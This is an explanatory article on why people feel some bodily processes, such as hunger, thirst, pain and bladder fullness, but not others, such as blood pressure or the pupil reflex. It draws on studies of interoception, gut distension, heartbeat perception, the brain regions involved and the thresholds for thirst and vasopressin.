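# Why some bodily and mental processes are conscious and others automatic

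## Which bodily processes are felt and which are not

The human nervous system regulates the body constantly, but people feel only part of that regulation. They do not feel it adjusting pupil width or blood pressure. It also regulates eating, breathing and sleep, and people feel this regulation as hunger, breathlessness and drowsiness. Physiologists, psychologists and philosophers have all tried to explain why people feel some of these processes and not others, but they have not agreed on an answer.

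A state is felt, or phenomenally conscious, if there is something it is like for the person to be in it, a wording that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Thirst is felt, but as far as anyone can tell, the kidneys' filtering of blood is not. Interoception is a wider term that covers all of the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior, whether or not the person feels anything.

### The cases

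In *The Function of Phenomenal States* (2005), the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella gave one of the clearer lists of felt and unfelt processes. He classed the pupil reflex, the narrowing of blood vessels and the work of the immune system as unfelt, and pain, hunger, thirst and the urges to breathe and to urinate as felt. The table adds some cases that don't fit clearly into either group.

| How often people feel it | Process | What they feel | What goes on unfelt |
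|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or almost never | Pupil reflex | Only a slight change in brightness afterwards | Matching both pupils to light, arousal and focus |
| | Blood pressure | Usually nothing, even when it is too high | Constant correction by heart and vessels |
| | Immune activity | Nothing of the cells' work, though soreness may follow | Recognising and destroying microbes |
| At times | Breathing | The breath, on attention; a strong urge when air runs short | The rhythm of most breaths |
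| | Heartbeat | Pounding during effort or fright | Most beats at rest |
| | Bladder | Fullness and urgency | Slow filling |
| | Stomach and gut | Fullness, nausea, cramp | Most mixing, secretion and absorption |
| Regularly | Hunger | A drive to eat | Tracking of the body's fuel |
| | Pain | Hurt, usually in a particular place | Some of the reflexes that protect the injured part |
| | Fear | Dread, an urge to escape | Much of the detection of threat |
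| | Sleepiness | Heaviness, a pull towards sleep | The build-up of the need for sleep |

People feel some basic bodily processes as well as higher mental ones. Hunger and the pressure of a full bladder are among the most insistent feelings people have.

A person tastes, chews and swallows food, then stops noticing it for hours while peristalsis (waves of contraction in the gut wall) moves it along, and becomes aware of it again at excretion. Morsella observed that people are conscious only of the phases of digestion and excretion that need coordination with skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the body and can be controlled voluntarily. This is slightly too simple, because people also feel gut cramps, which are contractions of smooth muscle, the kind that lines organs and vessels. Khalsa and Lapidus (2016), in *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?*,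 also include the oesophagus, stomach, intestine and colon in their list of interoceptive channels.

People easily feel sleepy, but after sleeping they have nothing to describe unless they dreamed, in which case they have plenty. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, class sleeping and waking as global states of consciousness, which differ in the overall level of arousal and awareness. Sleepiness is a particular experience within waking life. Asking whether sleep is conscious is therefore a different kind of question from asking whether hunger is, although both concern a bodily need.

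Even the processes in the top rows of the table can have effects that people feel. The scene looks slightly brighter as the pupils widen, but Morsella pointed out that this comes only after the reflex has run. Khalsa and Lapidus count abscesses and inflamed wounds among the painful interoceptive processes, so immune activity can cause pain, though the pain is felt in the tissue. It is therefore safer to ask whether a stage of a process (the sensing, the correction, the urge or the result) is felt than whether an organ is.

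### One loop, step by step

Most of the unfelt processes in the table serve homeostasis, which means keeping a bodily quantity within the range that life requires. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, credits the word to the physiologist Walter Cannon, who chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the quantity may vary within limits. A homeostatic loop needs a quantity to control, a sensor to measure it, a comparator to detect when it leaves the desired range, and effectors to bring it back.

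For blood pressure the quantity is a product of three others:

BP = SV × HR × TPR

In the equation for blood pressure, SV is stroke volume, the blood that the heart ejects per beat; HR is heart rate; and TPR is total peripheral resistance, which rises as the vessels narrow. *The Investigation of the Cardiovascular and Sudomotor Autonomic Nervous System* gives the example of someone standing up, which makes blood pressure drop. Receptors in the walls of the aorta and the carotid arteries then fire less, and afferent fibres (those running towards the brain) carry the change to the comparator, a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the nucleus tractus solitarius. Efferent fibres, which run outwards, then speed up the heart, strengthen its beat and narrow the vessels. This raises HR, SV and TPR, and the pressure recovers.

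The person feels none of this, except perhaps brief faintness if the correction comes late. People usually don't feel a lasting fault in the loop either. BMJ advises patients that they cannot feel their blood pressure go up and that most people find out from a check that it is high. WHO lists exceptions, including early morning headaches, nosebleeds and, in more severe cases, confusion and chest pain. But none of these symptoms is a feeling of pressure in the way that thirst is a feeling of needing water.

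A process can also go unfelt when higher parts of the brain control it. Billman explains that during exercise the brain unconsciously shifts the whole reflex to a higher operating point, so that heart rate and blood pressure rise together. He contrasts this with a person who copes with a hot room by opening a window or taking off a jumper. Both are higher-level adjustments that serve homeostasis, but the person knowingly makes only the second.

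The anatomical divisions of the nervous system do not neatly separate the processes people feel from those they don't. The somatic nervous system controls skeletal muscle and carries sensation from the skin, muscles and joints. The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, glands and smooth muscle. Its sympathetic division broadly readies the body for exertion, and its parasympathetic division broadly favours rest and digestion. The enteric nervous system, a network of neurons in the gut wall, runs much of digestion locally. Breathing depends on the diaphragm, a skeletal muscle, yet it continues during sleep. The bladder has a smooth-muscle wall under autonomic control and an outer sphincter of skeletal muscle under somatic control, and people easily feel when it is full.

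### Feeling, access and three senses of "automatic"

Someone engrossed in a film may realise at the end that they have badly needed the toilet for half an hour. Did they feel the discomfort all along without attending to it, or did the feeling begin when they noticed? This question requires a distinction between feeling and conscious access, which means that information is available to a person for report, reasoning and deliberate action. Fitch and colleagues stress that the distinction is conceptual. Feeling and access may turn out to be two aspects of one biological phenomenon, and whether either can occur without the other remains open. The distinction matters in practice because nearly all the human evidence consists of reports. When people in an experiment deny sensing something, this shows directly that they lacked access to it. It is a further inference, though usually a reasonable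 one, that they felt nothing.

"Automatic" is even more ambiguous. In its basic sense, an automatic process runs without deliberate control, and its results may or may not be felt. Writers use the word for at least three different situations.

Some processes never become conscious, however hard a person attends to them. One is the pupil reflex, which doctors can elicit even in comatose patients. Another is the regulation of blood pH (acidity). *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* (2026) gives pH as its example of a signal that operates outside conscious awareness.

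People can notice some other processes but normally don't. The heartbeat is the best-studied example. Researchers ask volunteers to count their heartbeats without taking a pulse, tap along with them, or judge whether a series of tones coincides with them. According to Khalsa and Lapidus, only about 35% of people can do this accurately at rest, and the rate is similarly low after a heart transplant, so it is unclear where the sensation comes from. The counting task also has a known flaw, because people who know their usual heart rate can estimate the answer. When experimenters injected isoproterenol, a drug that stimulates the heart, in a double-blind comparison with salt water, every healthy participant perceived the change at doses of two micrograms or more. An unnoticed heartbeat can still affect perception. *Making sense of sensation*, a 2026 paper on how people interpret bodily signals,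 cites evidence that touch and pain weaken during systole, when the heart contracts, whether or not the person is aware of the beat.

The strength of a bodily signal does not by itself determine whether people feel it, since blood pressure can rise to dangerous levels without producing any feeling. Strength still appears to matter, as the drug study suggests. *Hemispheric divergence of interoceptive processing across psychiatric disorders* lends this some support, noting that interoceptive sensations can dominate awareness during significant disturbances and motivate people to correct them.

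Finally, practice can make a task more automatic. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, but a year later can change gear while talking. Many psychologists have studied consciousness by comparing the same task before and after such practice. Morsella avoided this comparison because it risks confusing consciousness with attention. An experienced driver attends less to the gear lever but may still feel it in the hand. Practice also does not explain why nobody has ever felt their liver making bile.

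### James's question

In 1879, the American psychologist William James used this uneven spread of feeling to argue against the view, held by Thomas Huxley and others, that people are conscious automata whose feelings accompany the workings of the nerves but affect nothing. In *Are We Automata?*, James proposed looking at the "distribution of consciousness", meaning where it occurs and where it is faint, and asking whether something useful would be distributed that way.

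James began by comparing beheaded frogs with intact ones. A beheaded frog's legs twitch reliably when acid touches its skin, but nobody can predict what a frog with a whole brain will do. James thought this unpredictability was both the strength and the defect of the cerebral hemispheres. A brain that responds to very slight signs can adapt to almost anything, but an irrelevant stimulus can also make it respond wrongly. He compared the brain's responses to throws of dice, and proposed that consciousness loads the dice. The brain supplies the possible responses, and feeling strengthens some and suppresses others according to the animal's interests.

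If that is right, consciousness should be strong when the nervous system's response is unsettled and weak when it is fixed. James thought this was so, because habits and instincts proceed with little awareness, while consciousness is "agonisingly intense" before a dangerous leap. He concluded that consciousness looks like an organ added for "steering a nervous system grown too complex to regulate itself". He also argued from the fact that pleasures tend to accompany what is good for the body and pains what is harmful. In 1890 he repeated the case almost unchanged in *The Principles of Psychology*, and admitted that how consciousness could act on nerve currents was still unsolved.

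James's proposal fits the pupil, whose response involves little choice. It fits toothache less well, because a toothache at night is intense even though there may be nothing to decide. "Too complex" also needs qualifying, since the blood-pressure loop is complex and regulates itself very well. For James's argument to work, the system must have too many rival courses of action open to it. Some current theories in the survey by Fitch and colleagues do hold that consciousness settles between competing options in the moment.

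### The contrastive method and its limits

James was informally doing what psychologists now call contrastive analysis, which compares similar conscious and unconscious processes to find what differs between them. Morsella compared the pupil reflex, which happens entirely unconsciously, with carrying a scorching plate to the dinner table, which hurts and makes the person want to drop the plate the whole way. The reflex is intricate and finely controlled, so neither complexity nor control can be what makes a process conscious.

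The two cases also differ in many other ways. Carrying the plate involves skeletal muscle, a goal, some knowledge of the dinner's cost, several seconds of effort and possible injury. The pupil reflex involves none of these. Any of these differences might determine whether a process is felt, alone or in combination, or the deciding factor might be something that tends to accompany them. Morsella proposes that it is skeletal muscle. But with a dozen cases and almost as many differences, more than one theory will fit the table, and adding more cases of the same sort helps less than one would hope.

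Comparisons are more useful when almost everything except the experience stays the same. In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a face to one eye and a house to the other, and the viewer sees them alternately although neither picture changes. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that had learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. Shown the rival pictures, the monkeys alternated between holding and releasing it, much as human viewers report their perception switching, and recordings showed similar neural activity behind the switching in both species. The isoproterenol studies come close to this for the heart, since the same person does not notice their heartbeat at one dose but feels it clearly at another. They are slightly less controlled because the drug can also alter breathing and sometimes causes anxiety.

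Nobody can run such an experiment on the pupil reflex, because it has no felt version to compare with the unfelt one. The processes at the top of the table, which make the puzzle striking, are the ones for which felt and unfelt processing can be compared only loosely.

### Two different whys

The question of why people feel hunger but not blood pressure is about how bodily processes differ. It is separate from what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, which is why anything in a brain feels like anything. Someone could discover the exact property that all felt processes share and all unfelt ones lack, and still have no idea why that property should come with experience. Morsella treated the question of what felt states contribute to the organism as a separate "softer problem", and held that it lacked a good framework more than data.

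If feeling does a job that nothing else in the organism does, then there can be no "zombies", the philosophers' term for creatures that are physically able to behave just like people but feel nothing. Fitch and colleagues draw this conclusion, and grant that someone who thinks zombies are possible could accuse them of assuming what they need to show.

The softer question also has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is which nerve pathways and kinds of brain activity turn a bodily signal into a feeling, and the second is what an animal gains by feeling the signal. People might not feel their blood pressure because its signals do not reach the right parts of the brain in the right form, or because our ancestors could have done nothing useful about it even if they had felt it. Both could be true, and the second might be the evolutionary reason for the first.

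## How signals from the organs reach the brain, and why most go unfelt

Signals from the internal organs reach the brain mainly by two routes, the vagus nerve and the spinal cord. Both constantly carry information about stretch, chemistry and temperature, but people feel very little of it. Researchers disagree about which route matters more for feeling, and about where in the brain a bodily feeling arises.

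### The vagal and spinal routes

The vagus nerve connects the brainstem to the heart, lungs, stomach, liver and most of the intestine. Most of its fibres are afferent, meaning they carry signals to the brain, although the nerve is best known for slowing the heart and driving digestion. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, put the afferent share at 80%, and *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception‐mediated regulation of feeding* gives a range of 75–90%.

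When food stretches the stomach, the stretch activates the ending of a vagal fibre in the stomach wall. The signal travels up the vagus nerve to the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cluster of cells in the brainstem that also acts as the comparator for blood pressure. According to *The physiology, anatomy and stimulation of the vagus nerve in epilepsy*, the signal then passes to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay a little higher in the brainstem. Neurons there project to the hypothalamus, the amygdala, the thalamus (the main relay for the senses), and the front of the insula, a folded region of cortex that receives much of the information about the body's interior.

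Spinal afferents run from the same organs alongside the sympathetic nerves and enter the rear of the spinal cord's grey matter. Many of the fibres that carry pain, temperature and signs of tissue damage end in its outermost layer, lamina I. *Fatigue, interoplastic and nociplastic distress in myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* traces the path from there. A second neuron carries the signal to several brainstem nuclei, including the parabrachial nucleus, and to the thalamus, which projects to the back of the insula. The middle of the insula combines the signal with information from other senses. Stronger signals also engage the front of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help identify what is urgent. The two routes therefore start to mix in the brainstem, before they reach the cortex.

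Singer and Damasio are roughly right that the vagus reports on the body's normal working range and the spinal cord carries alarms, but some spinal fibres also carry routine signals. *Spinal Reflex Control of Arterial Blood Pressure* (Minic, O'Leary and Reynolds, 2022) describes low-threshold spinal fibres that fire constantly and register how full the bladder is or the consistency of the faeces. High-threshold fibres respond to stronger stretch and contribute to urgency and pain. A third group stays silent until inflammation makes it sensitive to stretch.

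### Where reflexes complete their loops

An organ can respond to a signal without the cortex. The shortest reflex loops stay within the gut wall, where enteric neurons detect a lump of food, contract the muscle behind it and relax the muscle ahead of it.

Other reflex loops run through the spinal cord alone. The physiologist Marshall Hall concluded in 1833 that the cord could organise responses to the organs without the brain, and later experimenters confirmed this by pinching the intestines of decapitated cats and recording a rise in blood pressure. Minic and colleagues add evidence from people. Brain-dead organ donors can show massive rises in blood pressure when their organs are stimulated, although their brainstems no longer work. In people with an injury high in the spinal cord, a full bladder or bowel can raise blood pressure dangerously, because the brain can no longer restrain the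 reflex. Such a person may feel nothing from the bladder and notice only a throbbing headache.

The brainstem completes a third set of loops, including those that correct blood pressure when a person stands up and relax the stomach during a meal.

A signal can set off a reflex and still travel on to the brain. Some of the spinal neurons that set off the blood-pressure reflex also send branches up to the brainstem, thalamus and cortex, so signals stopping at the reflex can't fully explain why people don't feel these processes. A signal can also reach the cortex without being felt. When researchers inflated a balloon in the rectums of healthy volunteers too slightly for them to notice, brain scans still showed a response in the cortex. It appeared in the same places as the response to inflation they did notice, but was weaker and covered a smaller area.

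### One meal

*Gastrointestinal Contributions to the Postprandial Experience* (Livovsky and Azpiroz, 2021) reviews what the gut does during and after a meal and how much of it people feel. Before the meal, the stomach is almost collapsed. As food arrives, a vagal reflex relaxes the stomach wall, so the stomach expands with little or no rise in tension. People don't feel this relaxation, but they do feel hunger give way to satiation. As they eat more, they begin to feel full, which they can tell apart from being sated, and eventually they lose interest even in a favourite dish.

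In one experiment, volunteers ate a comfort meal in steps until they could eat no more. Their sense of well-being rose to a peak, then fell, and was negative by the time they were completely full. A comparison of the sexes found that well-being fell below its starting level in women, whereas men ate more and still felt good at the end.

Meanwhile the stomach, pancreas, liver and intestine secrete litres of fluid, several times as much as the person has swallowed, and the gut reabsorbs nearly all of it along with the nutrients. People feel neither the secretion nor the absorption. The stomach gradually contracts again and squeezes its liquid contents into the small intestine. Fat arriving there relaxes the stomach further, which makes a large meal easier to tolerate, but it also sensitises the stretch receptors in the gut wall, so the person feels the meal more readily.

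Peristalsis, which people usually don't feel, moves what the small intestine cannot absorb into the colon. The colon always holds 500–800 ml of residue and microbes, and most people are unaware of it. In the six hours after a meal, the microbes produce another 200–600 ml of gas, which may cause bloating.

The amount and chemistry of the food don't fully determine how full a person feels. In another experiment that Livovsky and Azpiroz describe, volunteers ate a potato and cream cheese purée followed by a vanilla cream on one day, and the two mixed together on another. The ingredients, texture and temperature were the same, but the mixture tasted unpleasant, and people felt fuller and less satisfied after eating it. Healthy people who played a computer game while eating felt less full than those who ate in silence.

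### Tension, length and threshold

To measure gut feelings more exactly, researchers inflate balloons or bags inside volunteers and ask them to rate what they feel. Distrutti (1999), in *Gastric wall tension determines perception of gastric distention*, used this method to find out whether people feel the stomach's volume, the pressure inside it or the tension in its wall. These are hard to separate, because they depend on one another. For a thin-walled sphere, which a stomach only roughly resembles, they are related by Laplace's law:

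T = P × r / 2

Here T is the tension in the wall, P is the pressure inside and r is the radius. At a given pressure, a more relaxed stomach expands further, so its radius and its wall tension both increase.

Distrutti relaxed the stomach with the hormone glucagon. With the pressure held constant, volunteers felt the distension about 95% more strongly on glucagon than on salt water. But the volume was 174% greater and the tension 34% greater, so either could have caused the stronger sensation. (A sphere with 174% more volume has a radius about 40% longer, so the formula predicts a similar rise in tension.) Distrutti then used a new device that held the tension constant. Glucagon again let the stomach expand, by 80%, but the ratings did not change significantly. Only twelve people took part, so a small effect of volume could have gone undetected, and the result applies only to sensations short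 of pain. Still, it helps to explain why an ordinary meal causes no more than mild fullness. The stomach relaxes without people noticing, which keeps down the tension they would otherwise feel.

The length of gut being stretched also affects how readily people feel discomfort. Serra, Azpiroz and Malagelada (1998), in *Modulation of gut perception in humans by spatial summation phenomena*, distended either 3 cm or 36 cm of intestine. Volunteers reported discomfort at 31 mmHg in the short segment and at 20 mmHg in the long one, presumably because the longer segment activated more receptors. Inflating two balloons together also lowered the discomfort threshold by 20–30%, about equally whether they were 3 cm or 48 cm apart. Nerve endings half a metre apart are unlikely to influence one another directly, so the signals probably add up in the spinal cord or brain.

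The most telling of these experiments shows that gut reflexes and sensations can occur separately. Rouillon, Azpiroz and Malagelada (1991), in *Reflex changes in intestinal tone*, placed a soft bag in the upper small intestine of six volunteers to measure how tense the gut wall was, and inflated balloons at various distances above and below it. A balloon 8 cm above the bag, holding about 13 ml, made the gut relax by 21% although the volunteers felt nothing. A balloon 20 cm below it, holding about 16 ml, produced a clear sensation but no measurable relaxation. So a gut sensation isn't simply a reflex strong enough to notice. The study was very small, but each volunteer served as their own comparison.

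### When normal digestion becomes painful

People with functional gut disorders have pain, bloating or nausea, although doctors find no disease that would explain the symptoms. The most common of these disorders are functional dyspepsia, which affects the upper abdomen, and irritable bowel syndrome (IBS). People do not normally perceive the ordinary stimuli of digestion. Azpiroz suggests in *Gastrointestinal perception* that these patients do perceive them because their guts are unusually sensitive.

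Experiments with balloons support this. In *Somatostatin analog inhibits afferent response to rectal distention*, eight patients with IBS received either a placebo or octreotide, a drug that mimics the hormone somatostatin. The researchers then filled a rectal balloon until the patients reported each of four stages. *A somatostatin analogue inhibits afferent pathways* gives comparison figures from another experiment with octreotide.

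| Sensation | IBS patients on placebo | IBS patients on octreotide | Comparison experiment, placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First perception | 18 ml | 40 ml | 25 ml |
| Pressure | 46 ml | 89 ml | 95 ml |
| Urgency | 72 ml | 167 ml | 153 ml |
| Most they could tolerate | 102 ml | 202 ml | 211 ml |

On placebo, the patients felt pressure and urgency at about half the comparison volumes. The drug brought those volumes close to normal. It also lowered the unusually high pressure in their rectums, so the patients might have felt less because the rectal wall had relaxed. The comparison experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because octreotide raised every threshold there without changing the pressure. It also left intact the local reflex that relaxes the inner anal sphincter when the rectum fills. The drug evidently changed the feeling but not the reflex, which fits what Rouillon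 and colleagues found with their balloons.

In *Selective gastric hypersensitivity and reflex hyporeactivity in functional dyspepsia*, Coffin, Azpiroz and colleagues compared ten patients with twelve healthy people and found that the patients had weak gut reflexes as well as oversensitive stomachs. Livovsky and Azpiroz point out that the two problems can reinforce each other. If the stomach fails to relax, its wall tension rises, and oversensitive nerves turn that tension into pain.

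Some abdominal symptoms have little to do with the contents of the gut. Certain patients swell visibly after eating lettuce and blame gas. CT scans during an attack showed that their girth had increased without a significant increase in colonic gas. The diaphragm had moved down and pushed the abdomen out. Once the patients had learned through biofeedback to control the muscles responsible, lettuce no longer made them swell. In another experiment, patients with functional dyspepsia ate the same low-fat yoghurt twice and felt fuller when it was labelled high-fat. An unusual gut sensation can therefore come from the gut wall, the nerves, the skeletal muscles or the patient's expectations, and a balloon threshold alone does not show which.

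### Feeling the heartbeat

The heart gives researchers a cleaner signal than the gut, since it beats at moments that an electrocardiogram can time exactly. Most people still detect it poorly at rest, and the scoring of the counting task can favour a guess over real feeling. Researchers commonly calculate the score for each period like this:

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

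In a heartbeat counting task, someone whose heart beats 72 times in a minute can score 0.97 out of 1 by guessing 70 without feeling any beats. Someone who feels every second beat and counts only those scores 0.50. *Interoception as a Mechanism Linking Anxiety, Cardiovascular Disease, and their Co-Occurrence* recommends that people tap a key at each beat instead, so that researchers can check the timing. The choice of task can change the result. In one study of people with extra heartbeats, those with symptoms scored better than those without on the counting task but not on the modified one. Two recent meta-analyses found no consistent link between heartbeat accuracy and anxiety, although several theories had predicted one.

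Betka, Łukowska and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence toward the potential absence of relationship between temporal and spatial heartbeats*, asked when and where people feel their heartbeat. Participants heard five tones, each following the heart's electrical signal by a fixed delay of 0 to 500 milliseconds, and judged whether the tones coincided with their heartbeat. On average they placed the beat about 257 milliseconds after the electrical signal, and they most often felt it in the left side of the chest. But they discriminated poorly between delays, answering "yes" on about 63% of trials at the best delay, 200 milliseconds, and on about 50% at zero delay. They were also most confident at zero delay, when the tone came before the heart had contracted.

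People may not feel their heartbeats through the heart's own nerves, since some transplant recipients feel theirs even though surgeons have cut those nerves. Betka and colleagues also describe a man who had both his own heart and a mechanical pump. When asked to follow his heartbeat, he followed the pump, which he could feel against his abdomen. Much of feeling one's heart may therefore be ordinary touch, as the heart knocks against the chest wall.

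*Making sense of sensation* uses predictive coding to explain why people suddenly notice palpitations. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reacts mainly to errors in the prediction. A regular heartbeat matches the prediction and goes unnoticed, while a sudden change causes an error and draws attention. This explanation is plausible for the heart but less helpful for the balloon experiments, in which a person feels one unexpected stretch of the gut and misses another of nearly the same size.

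### Does the vagus nerve carry feelings?

Livovsky and Azpiroz find no clear evidence that vagal fibres directly produce conscious sensations after a meal. In their account, the signals behind these sensations travel by the spinal route, and the vagus mainly serves reflexes. Singer and Damasio, by contrast, consider the vagus central to what they call homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, well-being and feeling ill, and they treat these feelings as the foundation of all consciousness.

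Myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many nerve fibres, speeds up signals and keeps out interference. About 80% of the fibres in the vagus nerve have none, and the rest have only a little. Chemicals from nearby tissue can therefore alter a signal anywhere along a fibre, and because the fibres lie packed together, the electric field of one may influence its neighbours. Singer and Damasio infer from this that the vagus carries continuous, graded information about the body, unlike the discrete pulses of the fast fibres that serve sight or language. They think that the nerve and the body partly merge, and that feeling arises from this merging.

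This might be true, but it cannot by itself explain why people feel some processes and not others. The vagus also carries signals about blood pressure, which people don't feel. The spinal fibres from the organs are just as thin, and are also either unmyelinated or lightly myelinated, so myelin doesn't distinguish the two routes. Singer and Damasio note that nobody has yet confirmed electrical coupling between fibres in the interoceptive system.

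The evidence that the vagus contributes to fullness is more direct. *Gastrointestinal Vagal Afferents and Food Intake* lists signals from the stomach's vagal stretch receptors among the first to produce fullness. According to *The gut–brain axis in appetite, satiety, food intake, and eating behavior*, people eat less with a balloon of 400–800 ml of water in the stomach, and rats eat more for 48 hours after surgeons cut the vagus. Neither finding shows that vagal signals are themselves felt, because how much a rat eats does not show what it feels, and a balloon in a human stomach stretches both vagal and spinal nerve endings.

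The two positions may be compatible if they concern different feelings. Livovsky and Azpiroz mostly discuss sensations that a person can locate, such as fullness, bloating and cramp, while Singer and Damasio are more concerned with diffuse states, such as the general misery of an infection. Livovsky and Azpiroz also accept that vagal signals can strengthen or weaken the transmission of spinal ones, so the vagus could alter how full someone feels without carrying the signal for fullness itself. Studying people with a complete injury high in the spinal cord could test whether the two pathways contribute to different feelings, because the vagus bypasses the injury. If these people lose cramp and bloating but still feel sated, queasy or ill, the vagus probably contributes to those general states, though signals in the blood could also produce them. People whose vagus has been cut should show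 roughly the opposite pattern.

### Insula or brainstem?

Many neuroscientists think bodily feeling depends mainly on the insula. In their view, the back of the insula maps the state of the body, and the front combines this map with motives and context to produce something a person can feel and describe. Singer and Damasio instead place the foundation of bodily feeling in the brainstem, because a nucleus there, the nucleus tractus solitarius, maps the organs before the insula does. This order is weak evidence on its own, since the retina also registers an image before the visual cortex does, and few people would conclude from this that visual experience arises in the retina.

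Brain damage provides a better test. Betka and colleagues describe a patient with extensive damage to both insulae and the anterior cingulate cortex. After an injection of isoproterenol, which makes the heart pound, he still perceived the change in his heartbeat accurately. He lost this ability only when the researchers also anaesthetised the skin of his chest. He could therefore feel his heart pounding despite the damage to his insulae, as long as he could feel it through his skin. The result also suggests that the insula, or the damaged cortex near it, normally supports a second way of feeling the heart that does not depend on the skin.

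In 2013 Damasio and two colleagues reported on another patient, who had lost both insulae to a viral infection of the brain. As far as they could establish, he still had the full range of bodily and emotional feelings. One such case is enough to refute the claim that all feeling requires the insula. It doesn't show that the brainstem is sufficient, because much of the rest of his cortex survived and could have taken over.

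The insula does affect consciousness in other ways. *The Mind From Within* (Monti and Aglioti, 2026) describes experiments in which people found it harder to see images flashed in time with their own heartbeats. The effect disappeared in people with damage to the front of the insula. This part of the cortex seems to help keep the heartbeat from intruding on sight, which differs from producing the feeling of a heartbeat. *Beyond heartbeats* therefore warns against treating the insula as a single centre for interoception.

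Children with hydranencephaly provide a closer test of the brainstem account. They are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres, but usually have a working brainstem. The neuroscientist Björn Merker spent a week with five of these children and their families in 2004. He later reported that the children smiled, laughed, fussed and cried in ways that fitted what was happening around them. Some cortex often remains, and it might produce these responses. Merker doubted this because the children tend to respond better to sounds than to sights, even though the surviving cortex is more often visual than auditory.

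Whether the children feel anything is harder to establish, because they cannot say so. Crying and smiling are not proof, since the spinal cord and brainstem can do a great deal without any known feeling. But the children's behaviour is far more complex than a blood-pressure reflex. It varies with the person and the situation, and most people who care for them have no doubt that they feel pleasure and distress. If the carers are right, basic feelings do not need much cortex, and the insula makes them more precise and easier to report. If they are wrong, the brainstem can produce much of the outward expression of feeling without any feeling. Evidence from the adult patients cannot settle the question, because every one of them who could describe a feeling still had a good deal of cortex.

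## Hunger and thirst: from chemical deficit to felt need

Hunger and thirst both begin with a chemical change that people don't feel. The change triggers an internal correction that they also don't feel, such as the kidneys retaining water, and an urge to eat or drink that they feel strongly. Because the same deficit produces both responses, hunger and thirst allow a closer comparison of felt and unfelt processing than the pupil reflex and the scorching plate do.

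Fokas and Logothetis (2025) argue in *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* that some of the unconscious processes that follow a deficit lead to a feeling, while the rest never become conscious. The table shows both loops from the deficit to its repair.

| Step | Thirst | Hunger | Felt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | The blood becomes more concentrated | The body's fuel runs down | No |
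| Sensing | Neurons in the forebrain sample the blood | Neurons in the hypothalamus respond to hormones and glucose | No |
| Internal correction | The kidneys save water | The body burns less fuel to make heat | No |
| Urge | A dry mouth, a desire to drink | Pangs, a desire to eat | Yes |
| Behaviour | Drinking | Eating | Yes |
| Early relief | Thirst fades within minutes | Hunger fades during the meal | Yes |
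| Repair | Water reaches the blood | The gut absorbs nutrients | No |

### The thirst loop

Thirst depends most on the osmolality of the blood, which is the concentration of dissolved particles in it. *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* (Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery, 2018) gives the normal range as 275–295 milliosmoles per kilogram (mOsm/kg). Osmolality rises when the body loses water without losing as much salt.

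Two small structures in the forebrain, the subfornical organ and the organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis, detect the rise. Unlike most of the brain, they lie outside the blood–brain barrier, a layer of tightly joined cells that keeps many substances in the blood away from neurons. Their neurons can therefore sense the blood's composition directly. The brain then releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return water to the blood instead of passing it into the urine.

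The sensing neurons also drive drinking. Neuroscience News' *Had Enough Water?* describes mouse experiments that traced a path from the subfornical organ to a neighbouring region, the median preoptic nucleus. That region can make the animal drink and make the kidneys conserve water. If the human brain has the same arrangement, the felt and unfelt responses to dehydration separate only after the brain has detected it.

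A second signal comes from blood volume. When volume falls, the kidneys release an enzyme that raises the level of angiotensin II, a hormone that increases thirst. Hughes and colleagues report that this route responds to losses of more than 8–10% of plasma volume, whereas the osmotic route responds to a 2% loss of body water. The two signals can conflict, for instance when the blood is too concentrated but its volume is too high. Leib and colleagues note in a review of thirst that the body then gives priority to concentration.

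### When thirst begins

One possible explanation for thirst is that the kidneys compensate for small water deficits, and people feel thirsty only when the kidneys can no longer do so. If so, thirst should begin at a clearly higher blood concentration than the one at which vasopressin rises.

To look for the gap, researchers drip concentrated salt water into a volunteer's vein for about two hours. They take blood repeatedly, and the volunteer marks a line to show how thirsty they are. Thompson and colleagues (1986), in *The osmotic thresholds for thirst and vasopressin*, did this with ten healthy people and fitted a straight line to each response:

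thirst = 0.3 × (osmolality − 281)

vasopressin = 0.4 × (osmolality − 285)

Thirst is measured in centimetres along the line and vasopressin in picomoles per litre. Each equation applies only above its own threshold. At 283 mOsm/kg, a person would rate their thirst at 0.6 cm, and vasopressin would not yet have begun to rise. At 290 mOsm/kg, thirst would be 2.7 cm and vasopressin 2.0 pmol/l. In this group, slight thirst began before vasopressin rose to signal the kidneys to save water.

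Other sources give a different order, with vasopressin release starting before thirst. *Dehydration Influences Mood and Cognition* puts the vasopressin threshold at 284.7 mOsm/kg and the average concentration in thirsty people at 294. Hughes and colleagues pooled twelve trials with 167 participants and found that thirst began at 285.2. In the eight trials that also measured vasopressin, its threshold was 284.3.

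It is easier to judge these gaps as amounts of water. Suppose that a person's body contains 42 litres, a typical amount for a 70 kg man, and loses water but no salt. The water lost between the two thresholds is:

loss = 42 × (1 − C₁ / C₂)

C₁ is the concentration at which vasopressin starts to rise, and C₂ is the concentration at which thirst begins.

| Source | Kidneys start saving water (mOsm/kg) | Thirst begins (mOsm/kg) | Water lost in between |
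|---|---|---|---|
| *Dehydration Influences Mood and Cognition* | 284.7 | 294 | 1.3 litres |
| Hughes and colleagues | 284.3 | 285.2 | 0.13 litres |
| Thompson and colleagues | 285 | 281 | None, as thirst comes first |

A gap of 1.3 litres would give the kidneys plenty of time to act alone, but 0.13 litres is less than a glass of water. Even that small gap may not exist, because the margins of error around the two pooled thresholds overlap.

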